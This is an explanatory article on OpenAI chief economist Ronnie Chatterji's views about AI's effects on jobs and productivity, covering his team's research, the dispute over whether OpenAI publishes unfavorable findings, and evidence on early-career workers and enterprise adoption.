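# Ronnie Chatterji's public views on AI, jobs and productivity

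## Chatterji's job at OpenAI and the dispute over its independence

Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji is an American economist who studies innovation and entrepreneurship. He is a professor of business and public policy at Duke University, and in October 2024 he became the first chief economist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He had previously been a senior economist on President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, chief economist of the Commerce Department, acting deputy director of the White House National Economic Council, and White House coordinator for the CHIPS and Science Act, a $52 billion program to expand semiconductor manufacturing in the United States (OpenAI, 2024). Between these government jobs, he ran for state treasurer of North Carolina as a Democrat in 2020 and lost.

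He was still OpenAI's chief economist in August 2026. OpenAI's *AI and the Next Development Leap* (2026), the notice for an August 5 livestream, lists him in that post, and he gave a long interview in the same role that month. His views on AI and work get wide attention partly because he can see how people and companies use ChatGPT, which most economists cannot, but he also draws his salary from the company that sells it.

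### The role and the team

In the August interview, iCapital's *The Bridge Ep 018, Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI*, Chatterji recalled his wife asking what an AI lab needed with an economist. He said the job had no description when OpenAI approached him, and that the company more or less told him to write it himself. In its 2024 announcement, however, OpenAI said he would lead research on how AI affects economic growth and job creation, the economic effects of building AI infrastructure, long-term labor market trends, and how workers could benefit from the technology. OpenAI also gave the research practical aims from the start, saying in the same announcement that it hoped the work would help policymakers and others "maximize the benefits of AI" and help the company serve its own developers.

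Chatterji took over the economists from OpenAI's AGI Readiness group, Fortune (2024) reported. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could do most of the work people do.) The group's leader, Miles Brundage, left OpenAI the same month, and the company disbanded the group. Chatterji has since organized a team of about a dozen into three "pods." One studies the job market and the future of work. Another studies how companies adopt AI, a subject that Chatterji, a business school teacher, thought OpenAI had to address. The third studies what he calls the AGI economy. He told iCapital that this involves questions economists have not yet asked because they lacked the tools or were not thinking about the world in the right way.

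Chatterji has described a big part of his job as external. He explains AI's likely effects to governments, businesses and the public, and by August 2026 he had visited about twelve countries as chief economist. This is unusual, because technology companies have for years employed economists mostly to set prices and analyze data from their own platforms.

Chatterji's manager at OpenAI seems to have changed. In December 2025 he reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane worked for President Clinton and later for Airbnb and Coinbase, and has a reputation as an expert in damage control. OpenAI's *Senior Economist* (2025), a job advertisement from that July, also placed the opening in the Global Affairs department. A newer advertisement, OpenAI's *Economist*, lists a post on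 the economic research team under Finance, and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, has said in a company webcast that she has an economic research team. Chatterji therefore probably reports to Friar now, though neither advertisement names his manager.

### The vocabulary of AI and jobs

Chatterji's interviews and his team's reports rely on a few terms that are easy to confuse. A dental clinic with three receptionists can serve as an example to explain them.

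O*NET, a US Labor Department database, lists the tasks that make up each occupation. For a receptionist, these include greeting visitors, answering the telephone and scheduling appointments. Economists can use such a list to measure an occupation's AI exposure, which is the share of its tasks that AI could technically do or speed up. If a receptionist's job consisted of ten tasks of equal weight, and AI could do or speed up six of them, its exposure would be 60%.

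That figure doesn't show what happens to the receptionists, a point OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) also makes. Suppose each of the three books eight appointments an hour, or 24 in total. The clinic buys an AI telephone system, finds that two people can now book all 24, and lets the third go. This is displacement, in which AI does work in place of people and the clinic needs fewer of them. If the clinic has a long waiting list, it might instead keep all three, use the software for forms and reminders, and book 36 appointments an hour. This is augmentation, in which AI makes workers more productive while they stay in their jobs. Economists call a tool that works this way a complement. Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, rises by half in both cases, from eight appointments to twelve, so a productivity figure alone cannot show whether jobs disappeared.

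An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. If a dentist is ill, an ordinary chatbot asked for help might draft an apology to patients. An agent told to clear Friday's appointments would look up the patients, write to each one, offer new times and update the calendar. Chatterji told iCapital that he can think of agents as complements to workers too, even though they do whole pieces of work, because one person can set several agents to work and spend the time saved on something else.

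### The dispute over what gets published

In December 2025 WIRED published *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. The article relied on anonymous sources, four of them according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). They said OpenAI had grown reluctant to release research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses, and preferred to promote favorable results. One such result was a finding from Chatterji's team that AI saves its users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

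The staffer was Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher on Chatterji's team. He left in September 2025 and by December was working at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), Cunningham wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was caught between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. WIRED's sources said that at least one other member of the team had left in recent months.

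Some coverage went further. The headline of Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* attributes to Cunningham an accusation that does not appear in Cunningham's reported words, which describe a conflict between two roles. The claim that OpenAI holds back unfavorable findings comes mainly from the anonymous sources, and nobody has made public a finished study that the company refused to release. The claim is therefore hard to check, but it is not implausible, since people who still work at OpenAI, or hope to work with it, have good reason to stay anonymous.

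OpenAI's own description of the team gives some support to Cunningham's complaint. In its July 2025 advertisement, two months before he left, OpenAI called the team its "central hub for understanding and communicating the economic implications" of AI and said the successful candidate would "help produce thought leadership." A university economics department would not describe a job that way. In the newer advertisement under Finance, OpenAI asks for "rigorous empirical work" and says much less about communication, which may reflect a real change or only a different author.

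After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff in a message that WIRED saw. He said his view was "not that we shouldn't talk about" hard subjects. But he argued that OpenAI is more than a research institution because it puts AI into the world, and so people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes." This is a fair description of OpenAI's position, but it also comes close to conceding Cunningham's point, because it gives a reason why the company's economists should not work as independent ones would. Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studies disruptions as well as benefits. That may well be true, but a team can publish more every year and still be selective about what it publishes.

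Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo quotes a reply from Chatterji. He does discuss bad news in public. In the iCapital interview, he said his chief worry about the job market was people at the start of their careers. He praised *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the best-known evidence of harm to them, but warned that it does not settle the matter. That paper came from Stanford economists, however, and the allegation concerns what OpenAI does when its own economists find something similar.

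Complaints about publishing at OpenAI also predate Chatterji's tenure. Brundage, whose economists Chatterji inherited, wrote when he left in October 2024 that so many people now reviewed OpenAI's output that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics" he cared about. Fortune recalled that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had earlier berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticized the company. Neither case was about jobs or productivity, but they suggest that the pressure, if the sources describe it correctly, began before Chatterji arrived.

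If the allegation is true, OpenAI's research gives a misleading overall picture, though any single result may still be sound. For example, if the team were to find that AI had raised hiring in five industries and lowered it in five others, but released only the five favorable papers, every number in them could be correct and readers would still get a false idea of the labor market. Similarly, the accuracy of the figure of 40 to 60 minutes saved a day depends on how the researchers measured time, and Cunningham's resignation is not evidence against it. But the dispute does make the lack of an OpenAI paper reporting large job losses in some occupation a poor reason to believe there are none.

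The selection matters more because an outside economist who suspects a gap in the published record usually cannot fill it. Chatterji told iCapital that when his team releases figures on how people and companies use ChatGPT, it is offering "data that no one else has." He meant this as a service to the public, and it is one.

In August 2026 OpenAI published a report on how businesses use ChatGPT, which included several results that were awkward for the company. The journalist Forlini (2026) described them in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*. Total use by businesses hardly grew between October and December 2025, senior employees used the product least, and companies with higher revenue per employee did not use it more intensively than others once the researchers had controlled for other differences. A team that only did advocacy for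 OpenAI would have left these results out. The revenue result is less damaging than it sounds, however, because the revenue figures date from before the employees began using ChatGPT. It therefore cannot show whether the product pays for itself, and Forlini wondered why OpenAI had not extended the study to find out.

None of that report's five authors was independent of OpenAI, though being paid by the company does not make their analysis wrong. Three were employees, and a footnote discloses that the other two, the academics David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School, worked on it as paid contractors. Tambe also appears on OpenAI's list of "economists in residence," who join Chatterji's team part-time.

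OpenAI has since opened its data somewhat wider. Its Economic Research Exchange supports economists at Chicago, Berkeley, Yale and elsewhere in projects of their own. OpenAI calls this work "independent inquiry," but its terms limit that independence. According to its request for proposals, researchers must share intermediate findings with the economic research team and coordinate publication "through the agreed OpenAI review path." Such a review can protect users' privacy, but it can also delay or soften an unwelcome paper. The request does mention one real safeguard, a milestone called "design lock," when researchers fix a study's design. Doing this before the analysis begins makes it harder for anyone to change the method to get a more favorable result, but publication of an unfavorable result still depends on the review.

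## Which jobs he expects AI to replace, change or expand

Chatterji's main claim about jobs is that an occupation's exposure to AI does not show whether its workers will lose their jobs. He argued this before central bankers on June 30, 2026, at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, using the example of his father, who was also an economist. 杨 reported in *AI会带来失业？* that Chatterji's father got his first office computer in 1985. His work looked highly exposed to it, since he had been running his statistical calculations on a mainframe with punch cards and could now run them at his desk. The computer made him more productive instead of replacing him. However, the occupation of the keypunch operators who prepared such cards disappeared.

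Chatterji's other example was software development. He said jobs there have not shrunk as much as many people predicted they would as AI improved. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears*, he noted that people in San Francisco explain this with the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Chatterji called it "just a downward sloping demand curve." When the price of something falls, people might buy more of it "if demand is elastic," and most of his argument depends on that condition.

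His emphasis has shifted since 2025. In a talk at Duke that year, he said AI's brightest future was as a tool "to make us better at what we do" and a substitute for work people do not want, according to New India Abroad's *AI a 'complement' not 'replacement'*. In April 2026 he wrote that businesses and institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves, so people must avoid "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact." In August he told iCapital that in some jobs AI "could actually do the whole job." He still expects AI to change more jobs than it eliminates, but he now says more about who might lose out.

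### How the AI Jobs Transition Framework sorts occupations

The April warning comes from Chatterji's foreword to *The AI jobs transition framework* (2026), a report by Alex Martin Richmond, a labor economist on his team. Richmond sorted 921 occupations, which cover nearly all US employment, into four groups.

Richmond first looked at which tasks are exposed to AI, meaning that earlier research judged a language model could affect them, either alone or with additional tools. Occupations where AI could do little of the work, such as roofing, go into a group with "less immediate change." The cutoff is roughly 15 hours of strongly AI-applicable tasks in a 40-hour week.

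For the remaining occupations, Richmond estimated whether demand would grow enough to make up for the labor that AI saves. An occupation may grow if demand does rise that much. Richmond groups the others by what he calls human necessity, meaning whether a person must still do part of the work. The reason can be physical, as with nurses, relational, as with teachers, or legal, as with court reporters. Some rankings place court reporters among the most exposed workers, but most jurisdictions require a human to certify each transcript. Occupations that need people will "reorganize," perhaps with fewer workers, and the rest are at higher risk of automation. Many customer service callers would rather speak to a person, but a general preference like this does not count as necessity, so it does not protect customer service representatives.

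The table below gives Richmond's figures for the four groups. The two middle columns show the share of working time spent on tasks AI could affect and the share that ChatGPT use already matches.

| Group | Share of US jobs | AI could affect | ChatGPT use matches | Unemployment, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90% | 24% | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| Will reorganize | 24% | 67% | 15% | 2.9% to 3.2% |
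| May grow with AI | 12% | 72% | 23% | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27% | 6% | 4.5% to 5.1% |

Richmond expects pressure to appear first in 18% of jobs, but writes that the categories "are not job-loss forecasts."

OpenAI gives data-entry clerks, telemarketers and proofreaders as examples of jobs at higher risk; lawyers, accountants and financial analysts as jobs that will reorganize; tutors and personal financial advisers as jobs that may grow; and electricians and plumbers as jobs that will see less immediate change. Accounts of the framework differ on software developers, Chatterji's favorite example. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) and Kollmeyer, in *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, put software work in the group that may grow, which fits Richmond's view that demand for it is unusually elastic.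 OpenAI's summary, published about a week later, lists developers among the jobs that will reorganize, a group in which employment may fall.

### When cheaper work means more jobs

Demand elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity people buy for each 1% change in price. (Economists usually write it as a negative number, since purchases rise when prices fall, but the minus sign is left out here.) To see why this matters, suppose, in a simplified example, that AI lets web designers build a site with 10% less labor and the price of a site also falls 10%.

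Each site needs 10% less labor than before. If the elasticity is 1.5, customers buy 15% more sites and employment rises 3.5% (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035). If the elasticity is only 0.4, customers buy 4% more sites and employment falls 6.4% (0.9 × 1.04 = 0.936). In this example, employment rises only if the elasticity is above about 1.1, so it can fall even when lower prices increase sales.

The example assumes that customers get the whole saving. If the designers' employer kept half of it as profit, the price would fall only 5%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, employment would then be 0.9 × 1.075 of its earlier level, or about 3% lower. How much of the saving reaches customers depends on competition, and Richmond had no direct data on it.

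Richmond also lacked measured elasticities for most occupations and used estimates from OpenAI's own GPT models. Richmond gave the model a description of each occupation and asked how much more of the occupation's output people would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10%. For teachers, the estimates ranged from 0.3 to 0.45. Richmond calls the estimates "largely consistent" with published research, but the study of Wisconsin teachers that the report cites found 0.72, about twice as high. Richmond acknowledges that elasticity is the framework's "least directly observed" element. This is a serious weakness because elasticity determines whether a highly exposed occupation counts as growing or shrinking.

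Demand for a product can also grow without raising demand for the people who used to make it. "Now I'm writing code, you're writing code," Chatterji told Axios, explaining why people might want more software as it gets cheaper. But if an economist and a journalist write the extra code themselves, it creates no work for developers. The same distinction applies to travel agents, who appear in the European edition of the framework as an example of workers for whom lower prices expand demand. Online booking has already let people buy more trips while using fewer agents.

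### Two checks against data

Richmond then looked at actual ChatGPT use in each group, comparing how often each task came up in work-related consumer conversations in the second half of 2025 with how much working time Americans spend on it. OpenAI's main finding was that use was about three times as high in the jobs at greatest risk as in those facing less immediate change.

This supports the framework less than it appears to, because jobs at higher risk also contain far more work that AI could do. Dividing use by exposure in the table gives 26% for the higher-risk jobs, 31% for those that may grow, 22% for those that will reorganize and 23% for the rest. People in every group use ChatGPT for roughly a quarter of the work it could do, and this share hardly distinguishes jobs that AI might eliminate from jobs it might expand.

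Richmond also could not see the users' occupations. If a lawyer asks ChatGPT to proofread a letter, the conversation counts toward proofreading. The data therefore cannot show whether workers in the most vulnerable jobs were using AI more, as Axios reported. Heavy use for proofreading might mean that proofreaders are working faster, or that their customers no longer need them.

The other check was the unemployment rate, which rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three more exposed groups and by 0.6 points in the least exposed one between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026. If AI were already putting many people out of work, one would expect a larger rise in the more exposed groups. The result supports Chatterji's view that large-scale displacement had not begun by early 2026.

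However, Richmond sorted unemployed people by their most recent job, which leaves out anyone who has never had one, such as a graduate who has spent six months looking for a first job as an analyst. The check is therefore weakest for people entering the job market, the group Chatterji worries about most. It also counts someone who loses a proofreading job, takes work as a waiter and then loses that too as an unemployed waiter.

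### The European version

Just before Chatterji appeared in Sintra, his team released a European edition, *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (Richmond, 2026). It placed 14% of employment in the group with the most potential for automation, compared with 18% in the United States. Another 27% will reorganize, 12% may grow and 47% faces less immediate change. Richmond attributes the smaller automation share to Europe's mix of occupations, which includes relatively more manufacturing, skilled trades and care work. Part of the gap may instead come from the sorting rules. The European edition moved some occupations with little need for humans into the reorganizing group if their estimated job losses were very small, a step the American report doesn't describe.

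The median European occupation has an estimated elasticity of about 0.7. At that elasticity, employment in the web design example would fall by nearly 4%, so the framework's estimates imply that lower prices would not increase employment in most occupations. Germany and Greece have the largest shares of jobs with high automation potential, at 17%, while Luxembourg has the largest share that may grow, at 22%. These differences reflect only each country's mix of broad job types, not its laws or how quickly its companies adopt AI. Richmond did not check the European groups against actual AI use in Europe.

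### Chatterji's own list of safer and riskier jobs

In the August interview with iCapital, Chatterji said he expects much more demand for people in health care and education. He said countries have historically spent more on both as they became richer, and he expects people to want smaller classes and more help through difficult medical treatment. He also thinks financial advisers will do well if they emphasize the human side of their work, since many clients want what he called "a therapist for my money."

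Chatterji considers jobs most at risk if they are remote, involve little work with other people and consist of rote tasks. He does not expect AI to take them over right away. Where people remain necessary, he expects employers to reorganize the job around them.

His argument about health care and education differs from the one about software. Richmond's estimates suggest that demand for teachers barely responds to price, so cheaper teaching would not create many teaching jobs. Chatterji instead expects higher incomes to create them. If AI makes a country richer, its citizens and government can afford more teachers at any given price. This argument is plausible and has a long history, but Richmond acknowledges that the framework does not fully capture such income effects. The argument also requires the gains from AI to reach the people and governments that pay for schools and hospitals. If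 most of the money went to a few shareholders, class sizes might not change.

### Workers at the start of their careers

Chatterji thinks AI can complement experienced workers because they already know which questions to ask. He uses ChatGPT this way in his own research. Beginners have traditionally gained that knowledge in junior jobs. He told iCapital that law firms, consultancies and private equity firms hire young analysts partly to train their future leaders. He wants to watch this part of the job market most closely.

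*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), a Stanford study he has praised, measures what has happened to such workers. The economists first released it in August 2025 and revised it a year later. They used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 through June 2026. Together, these firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The economists divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure and tracked employment by age.

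Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the three less exposed groups, it rose about 10%. Employment in the more exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, which is the study's headline figure. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16%, but they used a different method that adjusted for changes at individual firms. Under the current method, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points since then.

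The details fit Chatterji's concern closely. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and young workers are losing ground mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them, rather than laying more of them off. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. These findings also complicate his point about software. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results monthly, shows large declines among software developers aged 22 to 25 and growth among those over 34, so stable total employment can hide a much worse market for beginners.

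Chatterji told iCapital that it would be wrong either to dismiss the study or to "anchor too heavily on it" before there is more research. He called other work on young people and ChatGPT "a little more correlational," but this study is correlational too, as its authors say. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the study's new version, adds that the estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up. However, the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, so high rates are a poor explanation for it.

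*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, similarly reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors. Their initial earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

Other researchers have looked for an effect and not found one. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) used a national survey and found no significant rise in unemployment in June, July and August 2026 for recent graduates relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed did not change this result. However, the paper found some evidence that unemployment was related to whether an occupation allows remote work, which is one of Chatterji's warning signs. The Economic Policy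 Institute's *Class of 2026* argues against AI as the cause because unemployment has risen for young workers both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

In 2025, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, compared how quickly workers across the whole labor market were moving between occupations with the pace in the early years of the personal computer and the internet. They found nothing unusual, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). Their analysis of October 14, 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, EconoTimes reported in *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

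Some of these findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford sample in November 2022. Even if all of them had worked in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall would be about 1.4% of total employment, which would be easy to miss in economy-wide figures. Unemployment can also stay flat while earnings fall, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop still counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu's results are harder to reconcile with a large effect because they looked specifically at recent graduates. Chatterji therefore seems right to be cautious about the cause and to treat this group as his main concern.

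### Amodei's forecast and the job figures

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, has made much more pessimistic predictions than Chatterji. In May 2025 he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, describes how his position has since changed. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans." In May he sounded more like Chatterji, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. In June he returned to his warning and suggested that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology.

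Amodei's May example also shows where Chatterji's argument might fail. If each worker produces ten times as much, employment falls unless customers buy ten times as much. Richmond's elasticities measure how demand responds to a 10% price cut, so they are a poor guide to what people would do if prices fell by 90%. Richmond accepts that AI could eventually make some work so cheap that demand cannot keep up, but does not know how soon. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Chatterji is therefore about timing.

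Amodei's head of economics, Peter McCrory, is closer to Chatterji on AI's current effect on jobs. In July 2026 McCrory wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market. Workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Anthropic's model Claude had not seen a larger rise in unemployment than other workers. He pointed out that Claude does not handle all the tasks in any occupation, and that complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its errors. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

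The US unemployment rate of 4.2% in June 2026 fits that view. It is far below Amodei's range, though his five-year forecast runs until May 2030. The rate can also stay low while hiring is weak, and in April Kollmeyer described a job market with "little hiring and little firing." Weak hiring hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one.

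## How AI spreads through companies and when productivity follows

Chatterji's remarks suggest that AI raises output per hour only after models improve, workers learn what to do with them, and companies then reorganize around what the workers have learned. He thinks the models are improving quickly and that the delay comes mostly from people and organizations.

### Capability overhang

Chatterji calls the gap between what AI models can do and what people use them for "capability overhang." At a conference in February 2026, he called closing it "the biggest story in AI in 2026," according to Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). He said workers often give AI tasks that are too small, as when they use a chatbot as a search engine, or too big, such as solving a billion-dollar problem. In August he told iCapital that the gap still kept him up at night and would be a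 "rate limiter" unless people closed it.

For example, a clinic manager could ask ChatGPT to go through last year's missed appointments and draft reminders for the patients who miss the most. That would be a better task than looking up a supplier's telephone number, which makes little use of ChatGPT, or doubling the clinic's profits, which is too vague a request to act on.

This explanation suits OpenAI because it places the problem with customers rather than the product. But Semafor pointed out that it offers the company little reassurance, since Betamax and the Palm Pilot were also good technology that too few people adopted.

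The best evidence for an overhang comes from comparing people who have access to the same models. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which lists Chatterji as last author, examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. It measures use in output tokens, the small units of text that a model generates. In June 2026, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the tokens that OpenAI's own workers generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined, compared with 63.3% for users at other organizations and 16.5% for individuals. Johnston and colleagues argue that these groups would use the models in similar ways if only the models' abilities mattered.

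OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) went further, declaring that models and tools were no longer the main constraint on organizations. Its *Enterprise signals* (August 2026) is more cautious about work outside programming. OpenAI acknowledges there that many office tasks are hard to specify and have no clear test of a good result, and it expects better models to help. Some of what Chatterji calls overhang is therefore a limit of the technology. For example, a lawyer may reasonably choose not to give a contract to an agent if checking its work would take as long as drafting the contract.

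### Workers who take on other people's tasks

Chatterji's team has found that many workers use AI for tasks that used to be someone else's job. "The boundaries between jobs are likely already becoming more flexible due to AI," he said in Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026).

He was commenting on a July study by his own team, *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), which found that 43.5% of occupation-specific ChatGPT messages concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation. That figure excludes general requests that could come from any job. The share among all work-related messages was 16.8%, which is a better guide to how common the practice is. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* puts the share at 35.2% for designers and 18.5% for engineers.

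Drew Johnston, the lead author of the Codex paper, described one use of Codex in a July discussion with Chatterji that OpenAI (2026) posted online. About 500 outside researchers had applied to the team's research exchange, and their proposals, some several pages long, were in the cells of one spreadsheet. The team's chief of staff, who had no programming experience, used Codex to turn the spreadsheet into a website where colleagues could read and rate each proposal. Chatterji saw this as an example of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Without Codex, the team would probably have struggled through the spreadsheet, so the website took no work from a developer.

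A second study, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), came out on September 16 and looked at whether such tasks become habits. According to 财联社's *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026), the researchers analyzed more than 1.5 million work-related messages that US users sent from April to July 2026. They inferred each person's occupation from the role or department given at sign-up for ChatGPT Business. A worker who used AI for a particular outside task in one month had a 23.6% chance of doing so again the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers with no record of the task in the earlier month.

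The new tasks stick to some extent, although about three-quarters of them did not reappear the following month. Among about 6,200 workers followed over the whole period, outside tasks they had tried before rose from 13.1% of their AI work in April to 25.9% in July. Some of this rise is to be expected, because the list of tasks a worker has "tried before" can only get longer. Coworkers seem to have had little influence. In workplaces where someone already used AI for an outside task, 3.1% of colleagues used it for that task the next month, compared with 2.5% elsewhere.

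Neither study shows how much of this work people did before they had ChatGPT. Workers have always done things outside their job descriptions, and they may be especially likely to ask AI for help with unfamiliar work. But *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study that surveyed engineers who use coding agents, found a similar pattern. When 74 respondents described the agent's main value, 31% named speed on their usual tasks and 30% named work in unfamiliar code, subjects or technologies. The value of this exploration is less clear. When asked what kind of value the week's tasks had created, 59% named "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value."

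### Which companies move first

Next, companies have to turn what individuals have learned into a common way of working. Chatterji considers this a job for managers more than for engineers. In a talk at Columbia Business School, he said that a small group of power users often gets far more from AI than the average employee, and that managers have to rethink training and workflows to spread those gains. One obstacle is that senior employees use ChatGPT less than junior ones. Six months after their employer adopted it, executives sent 13 fewer messages a week than early-career employees, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026).

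In 2025 Chatterji predicted that AI would first change lightly regulated sectors and those where skilled workers bring in the tools themselves. He also expected professional services, including consulting and investment banking, to change a great deal. That second forecast looks right so far. According to OpenAI, professional, scientific and technical firms recently led all industries in adopting Codex and in how intensively they built OpenAI's models into their own software. Census Bureau figures also fit his prediction about lightly regulated sectors. More than 60% of firms in computing and publishing, which face little regulation, use AI, compared with a quarter of all US businesses, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

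The evidence on regulation is otherwise mixed. Finance and health care are both heavily regulated, yet in December 2025 OpenAI listed finance among the three sectors that used its business products on the largest scale, and health care among the three growing fastest. Typical firms also generate similar numbers of tokens per user whatever their industry. But these figures cover only OpenAI's customers, so they leave out any hospital whose lawyers vetoed the purchase. They also leave out employees who use personal accounts at work, which makes the other half of his prediction hard to check.

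At Columbia Business School, Chatterji also argued that small firms can move faster because they can build their work around AI without replacing old systems, while large firms have to deal with regulation, risks to their reputation and their own complexity. His team's data support this only in part. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the August report that Forlini criticized, compared US public companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise with others that had not. Larger companies were more likely to buy it (the median buyer had 2,934 employees and the median non-buyer 424), but among buyers, smaller companies used it more per employee. The sample contains no private startups, the firms Chatterji's argument fits best.

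The same paper reports that output tokens rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and fourfold among firms that were already customers in June 2025. Those firms therefore accounted for half of the growth. If use in June was 100, total use grew to 700 and theirs to 400, so they added 300 of the 600.

### The gap between leading and typical firms

In August, Chatterji emphasized the gap between the heaviest users and everyone else. He told iCapital that firms in the top 10% used about eight times as many tokens per user as the median firm, up from two times about five months earlier. *Enterprise signals* reports that the ratio roughly tripled, from 2.6 in January to 8.3 in June. The comparison group is the middle 10% of OpenAI's enterprise customers.

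OpenAI's earlier reports shouldn't be used to extend this trend backward. Developments Today's *Enterprise AI may be entering a new phase of inequality* describes a previous edition in which the gap was 3.5 times, up from 2 times in April 2025, but that edition used a different definition of leading firms: those at the 95th percentile.

OpenAI also re-ranks its customers every month, so the top 10% in June may not be the same companies as in January. Agents generate far more text than chatbots because they carry out long tasks in many steps. If a tenth of firms switched to agents and the rest did not, the gap would widen sharply even if the extra text was worth little. In the previous edition, OpenAI calculated that typical firms would have closed only 36% of the gap by sending as many messages as the leaders. The company attributes the rest to deeper use, such as more complex requests, but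 longer answers would also widen the gap. It acknowledges that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value.

A more convincing sign of reorganization is the use of "skills," reusable instructions for how an agent should do a particular job. Each week 19% of active users at leading firms use them, compared with 3% at typical firms. To write a skill, someone has to work out how the job is done and record it in a form colleagues can use, which is close to what Chatterji means by changing a workflow.

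### OpenAI as its own example

Chatterji's main example of fast change is OpenAI itself. He told iCapital that OpenAI's researchers and engineers had almost completely switched to agents by January 2026, and that finance, marketing, legal and personnel staff reached the same level about four months later. He advised other companies to track and shorten the delay between their technical and less technical staff.

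OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) largely supports Chatterji's account. The average engineer was using Codex for most AI work by December 2025, and the average employee in legal, finance and recruiting reached that point around April 2026. "The same level" slightly overstates the similarity, since engineers now generate 99% of their tokens with Codex and the average lawyer or recruiter more than 85%. Johnston said in the July discussion that some departments made most of the switch within two or three weeks. He thinks this takes a champion and a team willing to rethink its work and write down what its members know.

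Few companies could copy OpenAI's conditions. Its employees know the models well, can use them without limits and work for managers who want them to experiment. Johnston and colleagues write that the company is "not representative of the typical organization today." At other organizations, only 17.3% of people using either product had used Codex in the previous 28 days. In July, Chatterji also asked whether OpenAI's trend previewed the future or reflected a "very novel and idiosyncratic" organization.

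The example also shows how fast people can change tools. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. That increase doesn't measure how much more they got done, and it is very unlikely that the legal department did 13 times as much work.

### From saved time to higher productivity

A survey that OpenAI published in December 2025 comes closer to measuring productivity. It covered 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies and found that AI saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day. If someone with an eight-hour day fills that time with equally useful work, their output rises by 9% to 14%. That would equal several years of ordinary productivity growth in the United States.

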